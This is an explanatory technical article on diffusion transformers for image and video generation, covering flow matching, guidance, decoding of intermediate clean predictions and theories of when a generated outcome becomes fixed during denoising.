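# Interpreting intermediate denoising states in diffusion transformers

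## How a diffusion transformer generates an image or a video

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image or a video by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps. A diffusion transformer (DiT) is a diffusion model built on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. Earlier diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, used a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture to a small grid in its middle layers and then expands it again. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer and beat every earlier diffusion model at generating ImageNet photographs from a class label. They also found that quality kept improving as they gave the network more computation.

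The design has since spread widely. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, lists DiTs as a dominant family and describes OpenAI's video generator Sora and the Stable Diffusion 3 series as built on them. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) places the Qwen team's own image model in the same family as Black Forest Labs' FLUX series and ByteDance's Seedream series. The successor model keeps the design, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026). Less is public about the image generators inside the big chat assistants. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's GPT-Image and Google's Gemini image generation as proprietary systems embedded in multimodal language models, which leaves open whether a diffusion transformer generates the images.

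Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internal state, so they mostly study models whose developers have released them: FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), PixArt and Qwen-Image for images, and Wan2.2 and HunyuanVideo for video.

Researchers study intermediate denoising states for both scientific and practical reasons. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, point out that people can see the prompt and the output but not the process that connects them. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, call understanding that process an open challenge for reliability, controllability and safety. If an object is missing from a finished image, the image alone does not show whether the model never registered the word or lost the object partway through denoising, and the two faults probably need different repairs. Intermediate states can also help save computation.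 Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026), in *Video Models Reason Early*, abandon unpromising videos after a few steps and use the saved computation for more attempts.

### From prompt to tokens

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Stable Diffusion 3. A model of this type first passes a prompt, such as "a fox and a badger on a blue sofa", through three text encoders: two CLIP models, trained to match captions with pictures, and T5, a language model. All three are frozen, meaning that training the image generator leaves them unchanged. They produce a sequence of 154 vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, that represents the prompt piece by piece, and a single "pooled" vector of 2,048 numbers that keeps only the coarse content of the whole prompt. Newer models often encode the prompt with a vision-language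 model instead. Qwen-Image, for instance, uses the last-layer output of Qwen2.5-VL.

Nearly all large image and video models work in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks an image to a small array (the latent) and a decoder restores it. Stable Diffusion 3's autoencoder reduces height and width by a factor of 8 and stores 16 numbers per cell, so a 1024×1024 image with about 3.1 million colour values becomes a 128×128×16 latent with 262,144. Training uses the encoder to turn images into latents, but generating from text starts with a latent of noise, in which all 262,144 numbers are drawn at random from a normal distribution. The user can set a seed that controls the draw.

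A transformer operates on a sequence, so the first layer cuts the latent into 2×2 patches and maps each one linearly to a vector, called a token. A 1024×1024-pixel image gives 64×64 = 4,096 image tokens, each with a position code and corresponding to a 16×16-pixel square of the final image. A 512×512-pixel image gives 1,024. Smaller patches capture more detail but require more compute, since halving the patch's side length quadruples the number of tokens.

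A standard DiT keeps the same grid of tokens from its first block to its last, so each internal vector corresponds to a position in the image. A U-Net changes the size of its grid across layers, and early interpretability work often studied its narrow middle, the bottleneck. Because a standard DiT has no bottleneck, there is no obvious single place to look, and results from a U-Net bottleneck have no direct counterpart.

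### The path from noise to image

Most current DiTs learn to denoise by flow matching, a training method that Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, introduced. Training takes a real latent x0, draws noise ε of the same shape, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)x0 + tε

At t = 0 this is the clean latent and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, x_t moves along a straight line from one to the other, at the constant velocity

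dx_t/dt = ε − x0

The network takes x_t, t and the prompt as input and outputs v. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the squared error between v and ε − x0.

The network cannot predict ε − x0 exactly, because many combinations of image and noise could have produced the same x_t. Training with squared error pushes its output towards the average of ε − x0 over all of them. At t = 1, where x_t is pure noise, the best output is that noise minus the mean of all the images that fit the prompt. Esser and colleagues therefore reasoned that prediction is harder at intermediate times than at either end, and trained on those times more often. Among the 61 formulations they compared, a version that did this had the best average rank.

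Generation runs the line backwards. From the current x_t the sampler takes a small step Δ against the velocity, a rule known as Euler's method:

x_(t−Δ) = x_t − Δ · v(x_t, t, prompt)

Suppose one of the latent's 262,144 numbers is −0.40 at t = 0.80, and the network outputs a velocity of −2.5 for it. With a step size of Δ = 0.05, its new value at t = 0.75 is −0.40 − 0.05 × (−2.5) = −0.275. The sampler updates all the numbers at once, runs the network again on the result, and repeats until t reaches 0. The decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

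A single step would be enough if the path of a generation were perfectly straight, but the path bends. Each training pair lies on a straight line, while the network predicts an average velocity over many such lines, and that average changes as x_t takes shape. The same velocity also gives an estimate of the finished latent, x̂0 = x_t − t·v (1.6 for the number above). This estimate changes exactly when the velocity along the path changes, which is where the path bends.

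Older diffusion models, including the original DiT, predict the noise ε instead of the velocity. Because x_t is known, either prediction can be converted into the other. On the straight path, ε = x_t + (1 − t)v. The approaches differ mainly in how they mix signal with noise and how much weight training gives each noise level.

Papers differ in which direction time runs. Lipman and colleagues put noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, while Peebles and Xie count 1,000 discrete noise levels. Here t always falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished output), so early steps are near noise and late steps are near the finished output.

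A step number is a poor substitute for t because the spacing and number of steps vary. Larger images need more noise to hide the same content, so at 1024×1024 Esser and colleagues shift the schedule towards noise, replacing t with 3t/(1 + 2t). This moves the midpoint of an evenly spaced schedule from t = 0.5 to 0.75, so half of all steps happen above 0.75. Batifol and colleagues give 50 to 250 network evaluations as typical for a flow-matching model, whereas FLUX.1 [schnell], a version trained for speed, commonly runs in four. "The first five steps" could therefore mean a tenth of a 50-step run or more steps than a four-step run contains.

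### Inside a transformer block

The tokens pass through a stack of blocks between input and output. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's current vector instead of replacing it.

The blocks also need to know how noisy the input is, because drawing a rough layout at t = 0.9 and sharpening fur at t = 0.1 are different jobs for the same weights. The usual solution is modulation. A small network takes t, often along with the pooled text vector, and outputs a scale γ, a shift β and a gate α for each layer. With h as the token's vector and F as the attention layer or MLP, the update is

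h ← h + α · F((1 + γ) · norm(h) + β)

where norm(h) is h rescaled to a standard range. In the variant that Peebles and Xie preferred, adaLN-Zero, the gates start at zero, so an untrained block passes its input through unchanged. They compared it with appending t and the class label as extra tokens. After 400,000 training iterations, modulation had nearly halved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones.

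Modulation applies the same scale and shift to every image token, so it can carry the noise level or the gist of a prompt but cannot place a fox on the left of the image. It was enough for Peebles and Xie, who needed to convey only a single class label. Conditioning on a sentence requires attention, and the pooled text vector used in modulation may then be unnecessary. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports dropping the text input to modulation in a later image model because it brought negligible gains.

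Text reaches the image tokens by one of two routes. In cross-attention, each image token computes a query vector, compares it with key vectors derived from the prompt, and receives a weighted average of the prompt's value vectors. Information flows one way, and every block consults the same encoded prompt. PixArt-α works like this, as *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) notes in adapting its design, and so does the Wan series. Joint attention puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets all of them attend to all the others:

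output = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of both the image and text tokens, so information passes in both directions between image and text. Implementations also divide QKᵀ by a constant.

Esser and colleagues trained cross-attention and joint-attention models on the same captioned images. The joint-attention model, which has separate weights for text and image tokens, clearly outperformed the cross-attention model. It also clearly outperformed a plain DiT that used shared weights for both kinds of token, so the gain did not come from joining the sequences alone. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), which describes a model for both images and video, gives another reason to use a single sequence: developers can add a new task, such as editing, by appending tokens, without changing the network.

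Joint attention complicates interpretation because the prompt's vectors change from block to block. In a cross-attention model, every block uses the same vector for "fox", which is the text encoder's output. In FLUX.1 or SD3.5, each block updates that vector using the image, so deep in the network the "fox" position may hold a good deal of information about the particular fox in the image, or about the sofa.

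Double-stream blocks use separate weights for text and image tokens, while single-stream blocks use the same weights for both. FLUX.1 applies double-stream blocks first, then single-stream blocks. It then discards the text tokens and converts the image tokens into a velocity with the same shape as the latent. The figures below come from Mazur and colleagues, from *DiT-Reward* (2026) for SD3.5 Large, and from the developers' reports.

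| Model | Output | Transformer | Route for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Images | 19 double-stream, then 38 single-stream blocks | Joint attention |
| SD3.5 Medium | Images | 24 double-stream blocks, 13 with an extra image-only attention layer | Joint attention |
| SD3.5 Large | Images | 38 blocks | Joint attention |
| PixArt-α | Images | DiT with added cross-attention | Cross-attention |
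| Qwen-Image | Images | 60 double-stream blocks, 20 billion parameters | Joint attention |
| Wan2.1 | Video | 14 billion parameters in the larger version | Cross-attention |

### Classifier-free guidance

Left to itself, a model trained this way tends to follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is the one that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed. During training the prompt sometimes disappears, and the network learns to denoise without it. (In their comparison experiments Esser and colleagues blanked each of the three text encoders independently 46.4% of the time, so all three vanished together in about one case in ten.) During generation the sampler calls the network twice per step, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

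v_guided = v_empty + s(v_prompt − v_empty)

A scale of s = 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w = s − 1. In the earlier example, if the prompted velocity is −2.5 and the unprompted one is −1.5, then s = 2 extrapolates beyond both to −3.5, which raises the guess at the finished number from 1.6 to 2.4. Ho and Salimans showed that guidance improves the quality of individual images but reduces variety, and Batifol and colleagues mention over-saturated images as an occasional side effect.

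With guidance, each step has two sets of internal vectors and three possible velocities, and the image follows only the guided velocity. Analysing only the prompted pass therefore leaves out part of what shaped the image. Some models avoid the second pass through guidance distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the guided result in one pass. Black Forest Labs used it for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]. According to Mazur and colleagues, the guidance scale enters FLUX.1 [dev] through the modulation.

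### Adding time: video

A video model follows the same procedure with an added time axis. The technical report *Wan* (2025), which covers Wan2.1, describes an autoencoder that compresses height and width by 8 and time by 4, except that it does not compress the first frame in time. An 81-frame clip at 1280×720 becomes 21 latent frames, and after 2×2 patching the sequence holds 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens, about eighteen times as many as the 1024×1024 image above. Wan's text encoder supplies 512 prompt tokens to every block by cross-attention. The Wan report's flow-matching equations use t = 0 for noise, while *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025), which builds on Wan2.1, restates them with t = 1 for noise.

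The network processes all 75,600 tokens together at every step. The first and last frames are therefore equally noisy at any given t, and they sharpen together rather than one after another. Halfway through a run there is already a rough version of the entire clip, including the ending, so researchers can study when during denoising a model settles on a motion. Newman and colleagues did this with Wan2.2-14B and HunyuanVideo-1.5, both flow-matching models.

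### Three objects called an intermediate state

Papers use "intermediate state" for different things, and findings about one need not hold for another.

The *noisy latent* is x_t, the partly denoised array. With Euler's method, it is the only result of the network's computation that carries over from one step to the next, so anything earlier steps have determined about the picture must be in it. Decoding it at an early step produces an image that looks like static.

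The *clean prediction* x̂0 is an estimate, made at step t, of the finished latent, and has the same shape as the noisy latent. Early on it decodes to something blurry and coarse because it averages over many possible pictures, and it is sometimes wrong about the final one.

An *activation* is a vector inside the network at a particular layer, token position and step. FLUX.1 has 57 blocks and, even at 512×512, 1,536 token positions, so recording one vector per position after each block gives 87,552 vectors per step. No decoder turns activations into pictures, and interpreting them takes extra tools, such as classifiers trained on them or learned dictionaries of features (directions that often match a concept). The network computes activations afresh at every step, so a concept that is active in block 20 at t = 0.9 affects the output only if it changes the velocity and therefore the next noisy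 latent.

### Three meanings of "a concept dominates"

In this literature, a concept is a property that a person can name and check in the output, such as an object, a colour, a style or a motion. The claim that a concept "dominates" at some step can mean at least three things.

A concept is *readable* if someone can recover it from a state. For example, if a classifier trained on activations outputs "fox" at t = 0.9, the fox is readable there. Readability depends on the tool as well as the model, so failing to find the fox may only mean that the tool was too weak. Even if a concept is readable, the model may not use it.

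A concept is *fixed* if later changes to the prompt no longer alter it. We can test this with an intervention, a deliberate change made to see its effect on the output. For example, we can replace "fox" with "cat" in the prompt at t = 0.9. If a cat appears in the final image, the fox was readable but not yet fixed. The definition has to refer to prompt changes because, with a deterministic sampler, the starting noise, the original prompt and the settings already determine the whole image at t = 1. Otherwise, every concept would count as fixed before the first step.

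A concept is *dominant* if it appears at the expense of another concept that the prompt requested. If the prompt asks for a fox and a badger on a blue sofa and the finished picture shows only the fox on the sofa, the fox was dominant. If both animals appear, both became fixed at some point, but neither was dominant. Because dominance is a relation between concepts, a study that follows only the fox cannot detect it. The Qwen team's 2026 report lists concept omission among the frequent results of prompts with several entities, and describes Qwen-Image-2.0 as reducing it.

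## Decoding the model's prediction of the finished image

The most direct way to inspect a run partway through is to decode an intermediate state into a picture. The decoder accepts any array of the right shape, including the noisy latent, but Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, call the result "noisy and uninformative". By the mixing formula, the latent at t = 0.8 is 0.2x0 + 0.8ε, so if the image x0 and the noise ε have equal variance, the noise contributes 0.64/0.04 = 16 times as much variance as the image.

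Decoders also differ in how much noise they tolerate, because most of them train on clean latents. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) added noise to the latents of the FlatDINO autoencoder. The decoded pictures looked the same as the noise-free ones until the noise strength reached 0.2, then degraded. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) found pronounced artefacts at a strength of only 0.1 in high-dimensional latent spaces. Tolerance of this size covers little more than the last few steps of a run.

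### The clean prediction

Researchers therefore decode the clean prediction x̂0 instead. Its formula follows from how training mixes image and noise. Subtracting t times the velocity ε − x0 from the noisy latent leaves the clean latent:

x_t − t(ε − x0) = (1 − t)x0 + tε − tε + t·x0 = x0

During generation nobody knows ε − x0, so the network's output takes its place:

x̂0 = x_t − t·v(x_t, t)

This is a single Euler step from t to 0. As *CorrFlow* (2026) points out, the error in x̂0 is the error in the velocity multiplied by t. A velocity error of 0.1 shifts the prediction by 0.09 at t = 0.9 and by 0.01 at t = 0.1.

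The sampler has already computed v, so the only extra computation is running the decoder. For the video models that Newman and colleagues studied, one decoding took about as long as 1.5 network evaluations. The method also works on older models. Peng and Gao (2026) prove in *x-Prediction Is All You Need* that x_t and its velocity determine x0 under all the common noise schedules, including those of noise-predicting U-Nets such as SDXL. They show both kinds of decoded picture side by side. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (2026) does the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and SD3.5, and layout and objects are recognisable in the early clean predictions.

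Rewriting the sampler's update in terms of x̂0 makes its role clearer:

x_(t−Δ) = (1 − Δ/t)·x_t + (Δ/t)·x̂0

Each step moves the latent a fraction Δ/t of the way towards the current prediction, or about 6% when t = 0.8 and Δ = 0.05. Only the latent carries over to the next step, so the model computes each prediction from the latent and doesn't edit the previous prediction, though the decoded predictions may look like successive drafts of one picture.

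### Why the prediction is an average

The clean prediction inherits its averaging from the velocity. Writing E[ε − x0 | x_t] for the ideal velocity, the probability-weighted average over all pairs of image and noise compatible with x_t, gives

x̂0 = x_t − t·E[ε − x0 | x_t] = E[x_t − t(ε − x0) | x_t] = E[x0 | x_t]

The middle step is valid because x_t is the same for every pair in the average. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2025) derive the same result in *The Generation Phases of Flow Matching*. NVIDIA's *Generative AI Research Spotlight* describes the output a denoiser must produce as "the blurry average of all possible clean images". If the training loss favored sharper output, the theory behind the sampler would no longer hold.

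Suppose that half the images compatible with x_t have the fox at the left end of the sofa and half have it at the right. The ideal x̂0 under squared error is the average of these images, so it contains two faint foxes. Squared-error training is enough to produce this overlay, without the model comparing candidates or searching among them. Because the averaging happens in the latent and the decoder is nonlinear, the decoded picture only approximates a double exposure. Wang and colleagues interpret overlays in video predictions as exploration and argue that uncertainty alone does not explain them.

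Most early predictions look blurred rather than doubled. *The paradox of diffusion distillation* explains that noise hides fine detail before it hides coarse layout. The images compatible with the noisy input therefore agree on the large shapes and differ in the details, which average out.

For a finite training set, Gagneux and colleagues write the average out explicitly. In the notation used here, with x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the i-th training image:

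x̂0 = Σ λ_i · x⁽ⁱ⁾, where λ_i is proportional to exp(−‖x_t − (1 − t)x⁽ⁱ⁾‖² / 2t²)

The prediction is a weighted average of the images in the dataset. An image gets more weight when x_t is closer to a copy of that image with its values scaled down. At t = 1, all images have equal weight, so the prediction is the mean of the dataset. Near t = 0, a single image has nearly all the weight.

A network that matched this formula perfectly could only reproduce its training images, but real networks depart from it. Gagneux and colleagues measured how sharply the velocity changes with x_t in models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Under the formula, this sensitivity spikes between about t = 0.9 and t = 0.7, but the trained models had no such spike. They had learned a smoother function, and according to the paper, this smoothness steers runs away from copies of the training data.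 A real model's x̂0 is therefore an approximate average over a wider range of images than the training set contains.

### A case with two outcomes

The smallest example has an "image" of one number, x0, which is +a or −a with equal probability. Given x0, the noisy value x_t follows a normal distribution with mean (1 − t)x0 and standard deviation t. Dividing the two normal densities gives the odds of +a against −a:

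P(+a)/P(−a) = exp(2(1 − t)·a·x_t / t²)

The average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its probability, is then

x̂0 = a·P(+a) − a·P(−a) = a·tanh((1 − t)·a·x_t / t²)

With a = 1, the formula gives tanh(0.094), or about 0.09, at t = 0.8 and x_t = 0.3. The finished output has a 55% chance of being +1 and a 45% chance of being −1, and the prediction is a value between the two outputs that no finished output can have. At t = 0.3 and x_t = 0.7, the formula gives tanh(5.4), which is almost exactly 1, and the chance of −1 is about one in 54,000.

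Running Euler's method from x_t = 0.3 at t = 0.8, in steps of 0.1, produces these values:

| t | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_t | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| x̂0 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Decoded as pictures, the bottom row would look like two alternatives competing until one wins. Yet all that happens at each step is one evaluation of tanh. (When one outcome wins depends on how far apart the two are, which the theory of commitment works out.)

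This run was going to end at +1 from the start. The two outcomes are symmetric, so a path that starts at exactly 0 stays there. Paths of a deterministic sampler never cross, so every positive x_t ends at +1. The network has no information about that end point, as *Learning the integral of a diffusion model* (2026) points out, because it receives only the current latent and the noise level. Its prediction can therefore be blurred even when the run's outcome is already settled.

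Stochastic samplers add fresh noise at each step, so runs from the same intermediate state can end at different points. An ideal stochastic sampler started from x_t = 0.3 at t = 0.8 would finish at −1 in about 45% of runs. The deterministic sampler has the same x̂0 at that point, but x̂0 is an average over the run's possible endpoints only for the stochastic sampler.

Finishing a deterministic run in a few large steps gives an estimate of its final image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) used five steps per state and reports better estimates than the one-step prediction gives, though the method requires extra network evaluations.

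*Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) shows that guidance extrapolates from the unprompted average through the prompted one. The guided prediction may therefore not be an average of possible finished images. Suppose a finished value can only be +1 or −1, the unprompted prediction is 0.1, and the prompted one is 0.5. A guidance scale of s = 4 then gives 0.1 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.7, which is higher than any average of +1 and −1. Reports of predictions decoded from a guided run should therefore state whether they used the prompted, unprompted or guided velocity, because only the first two give averages.

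### How well early predictions match the final image

Peng and Gao split the expected squared error of x̂0 into the network's own error, which better training could reduce, and the variance of x0 given x_t, which no network can remove. In the two-outcome case this variance is 1 − x̂0², so even a perfect model has an expected squared error of 0.99 at t = 0.8, x_t = 0.3. In their tests on SDXL and SD3.5 Medium, the decoded predictions stopped visibly improving about two thirds of the way through the steps.

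*Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) scored clean predictions and final images from FLUX.1 [dev] for 1,000 prompts. The scores of an early prediction correlated with those of the final image at 0.68 for PickScore, a model of human preference, and 0.72 for CLIP, which measures the match to the prompt. At the next scored step, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.88. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained, so an early prediction is a useful but rough guide to the final image's score.

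Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring models. *Rethinking Test Time Scaling for Flow-Matching Generative Models* (2025) found that scoring models trained only on clean images rank early predictions differently from the finished images. To correct this, the paper retrained the scoring model on decoded predictions, using the final image's score as the target.

### Maps at different depths within one step

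Denoising may also happen across the network's layers within a single step. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this in two image DiTs, PixArt-Σ and Hunyuan-DiT, in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*. At every tenth denoising step, they recorded the activations after self-attention in the first layer and at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth. They averaged the activations over all channels to get one number per image token, then displayed the numbers as a map. The maps from the first layer look noisy, those from the middle look cleaner, and those from three quarters of the way through look sharp.

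The direct evidence is a set of example pictures that Lim and colleagues describe as "representative". They do not measure how noise varies with depth over a larger set of images. Averaging over channels may also exaggerate the effect, because noise that differs between channels partly cancels. They leave out the last layers, reasoning that these mainly output the noise prediction.

They offer a theoretical reason to expect the trend. Attention outputs a weighted average over tokens, and averaging reduces noise. If each token carries independent noise with standard deviation σ, the output's noise has standard deviation σ·√(Σw_j²), where w_j is the weight on token j. Equal weights on 4,096 tokens would divide the noise by 64, while putting all the weight on one token would leave it unchanged. The independence assumption is reasonable at the input but weaker in later layers, because earlier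 layers have mixed the tokens. A block also adds the attention output to the token's existing vector, so the original noise can persist.

The quantitative evidence on layer depth is indirect. Lim and colleagues built a correction method, DUNE, that detects abrupt changes in activations between steps and pulls the activations back towards a running average. They applied it to one layer of PixArt-Σ at a time and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better).

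| Corrected layer of PixArt-Σ | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75 |
| 1 of 28 | 31.65 |
| 7 of 28 | 30.14 |
| 14 of 28 | 28.95 |
| 21 of 28 | 27.80 |
| 28 of 28 | 32.68 |

Only the correction at three quarters of the model's depth improved on the unmodified model. This is consistent with a cleaner region there, but the correction could work better at that depth for other reasons.

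The maps omit the final layers, but these layers still contain information about the image. *Decoding Without a Decoder* (2026) reports that a linear transformation fitted from a pretrained DiT's last-layer tokens directly to pixels recovers most of the image structure.

### What a decoded prediction cannot show

If a fox appears in the decoded prediction x̂0 at t = 0.7, the picture does not show whether it came from the word "fox" in the prompt, the starting noise or the rest of the scene. Later denoising steps may still change or remove the fox.

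A decoded prediction is also an average over the images compatible with the noisy state, so it doesn't show how those images differ. In the one-number example, a prediction of 0 could result from an even chance of +1 and −1 or, if 0 were also a possible outcome, from near certainty of 0. Similarly, a grey patch in a decoded picture may be fog or an average of black and white fur. A concept present in 5% of the compatible images adds only about 5% of its usual contrast, which is too little to notice.

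Activations may contain more information than any decoded picture. In *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Guo, Wei and Jing (2026) trained small networks to predict the final image's quality scores from activations a fifth of the way through the run. For SD3.5 Medium, SD3.5 Large and FLUX.1 [dev], the predicted ranking correlated with the real one at 0.99 for the preference model ImageReward and between 0.67 and 0.70 for an aesthetic score. The latent still looks like noise at that point, but the clean prediction is a stronger baseline and may already show some of the same information.

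Finally, some of what appears in the picture may come from the decoder. An average of several latents need not resemble the latent of any real image, so an early x̂0 can fall outside the decoder's training data even if it contains no visible noise. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that common autoencoders are fragile because their training rewards exact reconstruction so heavily that the valid latents shrink into a thin region, and small departures from it can make decoding fail. The paper demonstrates this in a two-dimensional toy model and supports it with a mathematical analysis. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) found that training a decoder on noisy latents improved generated images but slightly harmed reconstruction.

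These experiments perturbed latents with noise, but an early clean prediction differs from real latents by being too smooth. The experiments did not test how decoders handle overly smooth latents, so a smear or strange texture in an early picture is weak evidence about the diffusion transformer.

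## Theory of when an outcome becomes fixed

In the one-number example, the prediction moved from 0.09 to 1.00 as t fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Several theories describe a similar change for whole images. At high noise, a run can still end in any of several classes, but once the noise has fallen through a fairly narrow range, it can end in only one. The theories use the statistics of the training data to predict where this range lies.

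With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the class, so the claim that the class becomes fixed partway through denoising makes sense only for a stochastic sampler. To test it, researchers pause a run, continue it many times from the same state with fresh noise, and count how often each class comes out. If 11 of 12 continuations end as a horse, the state is nearly committed to "horse". Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, calls the probability of ending in a given class the committor. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) treats these probabilities as a soft partition of all noisy states. A deterministic sampler instead gives each class a region with a definite border, and the region's share of the starting noise equals the class's share of the data.

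Commitment in this sense is weaker than being fixed, which requires that later prompt changes have no effect. Fresh noise does not change the velocity function, but a new prompt changes the velocity at every remaining step, so it might still move a committed state to another class.

### A centre that loses its stability

Most of this theory uses the variance-preserving process, the noising scheme of many older diffusion models. It mixes clean data x0 with standard normal noise z:

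x_s = e^(−s)·x0 + √(1 − e^(−2s))·z

The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so data with unit variance keep it. The time s runs from 0 (clean data) to infinity (pure noise) and is a different scale from t. To convert, we match the ratio of signal to noise:

e^(−s) / √(1 − e^(−2s)) = (1 − t)/t

*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) starts with a data set of two points, −1 and +1. It models the stochastic sampler as a particle that rolls through a landscape under random pushes. At high noise, the landscape has one valley, at 0, and the particle rolls back after every push. When the signal factor e^(−s) reaches √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64, at t ≈ 0.54, the valley floor becomes a hilltop with a new valley on each side. The effects of pushes near that moment grow instead of dying out, and they largely determine where the run ends. Physicists call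 this spontaneous symmetry breaking because each run ends on one side even though the landscape stays symmetric.

Raya and Ambrogioni also prove that the centre must become unstable for any finite data set whose points average to zero and lie equally far from the origin. The proof gives only the latest point at which the first break can happen, not the earliest.

The idea was tested on models trained on five image sets, including CIFAR-10 and small versions of ImageNet and CelebA. Generation started late, from pure noise at a level where the state should already contain some signal. As the start was delayed further, image quality stayed roughly steady up to a certain point and then fell sharply. This is consistent with an early phase in which the state carries little information, but it does not show which feature of the image the later steps determine.

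### The speciation time

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) worked out when the split between classes happens. They call this split speciation, by analogy with evolution. They assume two classes, a very large number of dimensions and training examples, a network that has learned the ideal denoiser exactly, and a difference between the classes that dominates the variance of the data.

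Let Λ be the largest variance of the data along any direction. After noising for time s, the variance along that direction is

Λe^(−2s) + (1 − e^(−2s))

The first term comes from the difference between the classes and the second from the noise, which is close to 1 when s is large. The noise blurs the classes together once the terms are about equal, at Λe^(−2s) = 1. Solving for s gives the speciation time:

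t_S = ½ log Λ

The logarithm is natural, and t_S is a value of s despite its name. Biroli and colleagues derive the same condition starting from the noise end, where the density is almost a single Gaussian bump. The top of this bump stops being stable along the main direction when Λe^(−2s) reaches 1. They describe their results as having the rigour of theoretical physics, so neither derivation is a proof. The condition depends only on the distribution of noisy states, so it also applies to flow matching at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

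Suppose the data form two equally common clusters, centred at +0.5 and −0.5 in each of 1,024 coordinates, with unit variance around each centre. Each centre lies √(1,024 × 0.25) = 16 from the origin, so Λ ≈ 16² = 256. Then t_S = ½ log 256 ≈ 2.77, the signal factor is 1/16, and the flow-matching time is t ≈ 0.94.

At that point the signal in any single coordinate is 0.5/16, or about 0.03, against noise of about 1, so one coordinate is too noisy to tell the clusters apart. But all 1,024 coordinates shift together, and pooling them raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √1,024 = 32, to 1. A coarse distinction, such as a bright or dark background, also shifts many values together, which is why the two kinds of image can separate so close to pure noise. The one-number example has nothing to pool, so signal and noise are equal only at t = 0.5.

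The outcome becomes fixed gradually, and the speciation time t_S falls in the middle of that change. Biroli and colleagues calculate the probability that two continuations of the same state end in the same cluster, which is 0.5 by chance and about 0.775 at t_S. In the example above, their formula gives a probability that rises from 0.60 at t = 0.97 to 0.97 at t = 0.89. In a run of 50 evenly spaced steps, t reaches 0.94 after three steps. On the shifted schedule that Stable Diffusion 3 uses for 1024×1024 images, reaching 0.94 takes about eight steps.

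Biroli and colleagues then trained U-Nets on image sets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores from ImageNet. The last column gives their predictions converted to flow-matching time.

| Image set | Numbers per image | Λ | t_S | Equivalent t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16×16 pixels | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet, 32×32 pixels | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 0.77 |
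| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 0.89 |

In runs restarted from intermediate states, the agreement curves of the five sets looked much alike once the time axis was divided by each set's predicted t_S, which is good evidence for the formula as a rough guide. However, the formula assumes a large Λ, and 3.05 is not large. The models also worked on small images without an autoencoder, so these values of t do not transfer to the latents of FLUX.1 or SD3.5.

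### Classes within classes

Real images have more than two classes, and the classes have subclasses. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) proves a result for mixtures of many clusters. If we add noise to a picture of a brown cat up to time s and then denoise it, a little noise still gives a brown cat, while a lot of noise could give anything. In between, there may be a window of times when the result is a random cat of any colour. This window starts once the noise has hidden the difference between brown cats and other cats, and ends when the noise begins to hide the difference between cats and everything else.

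For Gaussian clusters with equal spread, the ends of the window depend mainly on the logarithms of two distances. If cat clusters lie at most 10 apart and every other cluster lies at least 100 from them, the window runs from about log 10 ≈ 2.3 to log 100 ≈ 4.6, leaving out correction terms. In flow-matching time, it runs from t ≈ 0.91 to 0.99. A feature has a window only if the images that share it lie much closer to one another than to the rest. For clusters nested inside clusters, Li and Chen order these windows in a sequence, with the broadest distinction settled at the highest noise.

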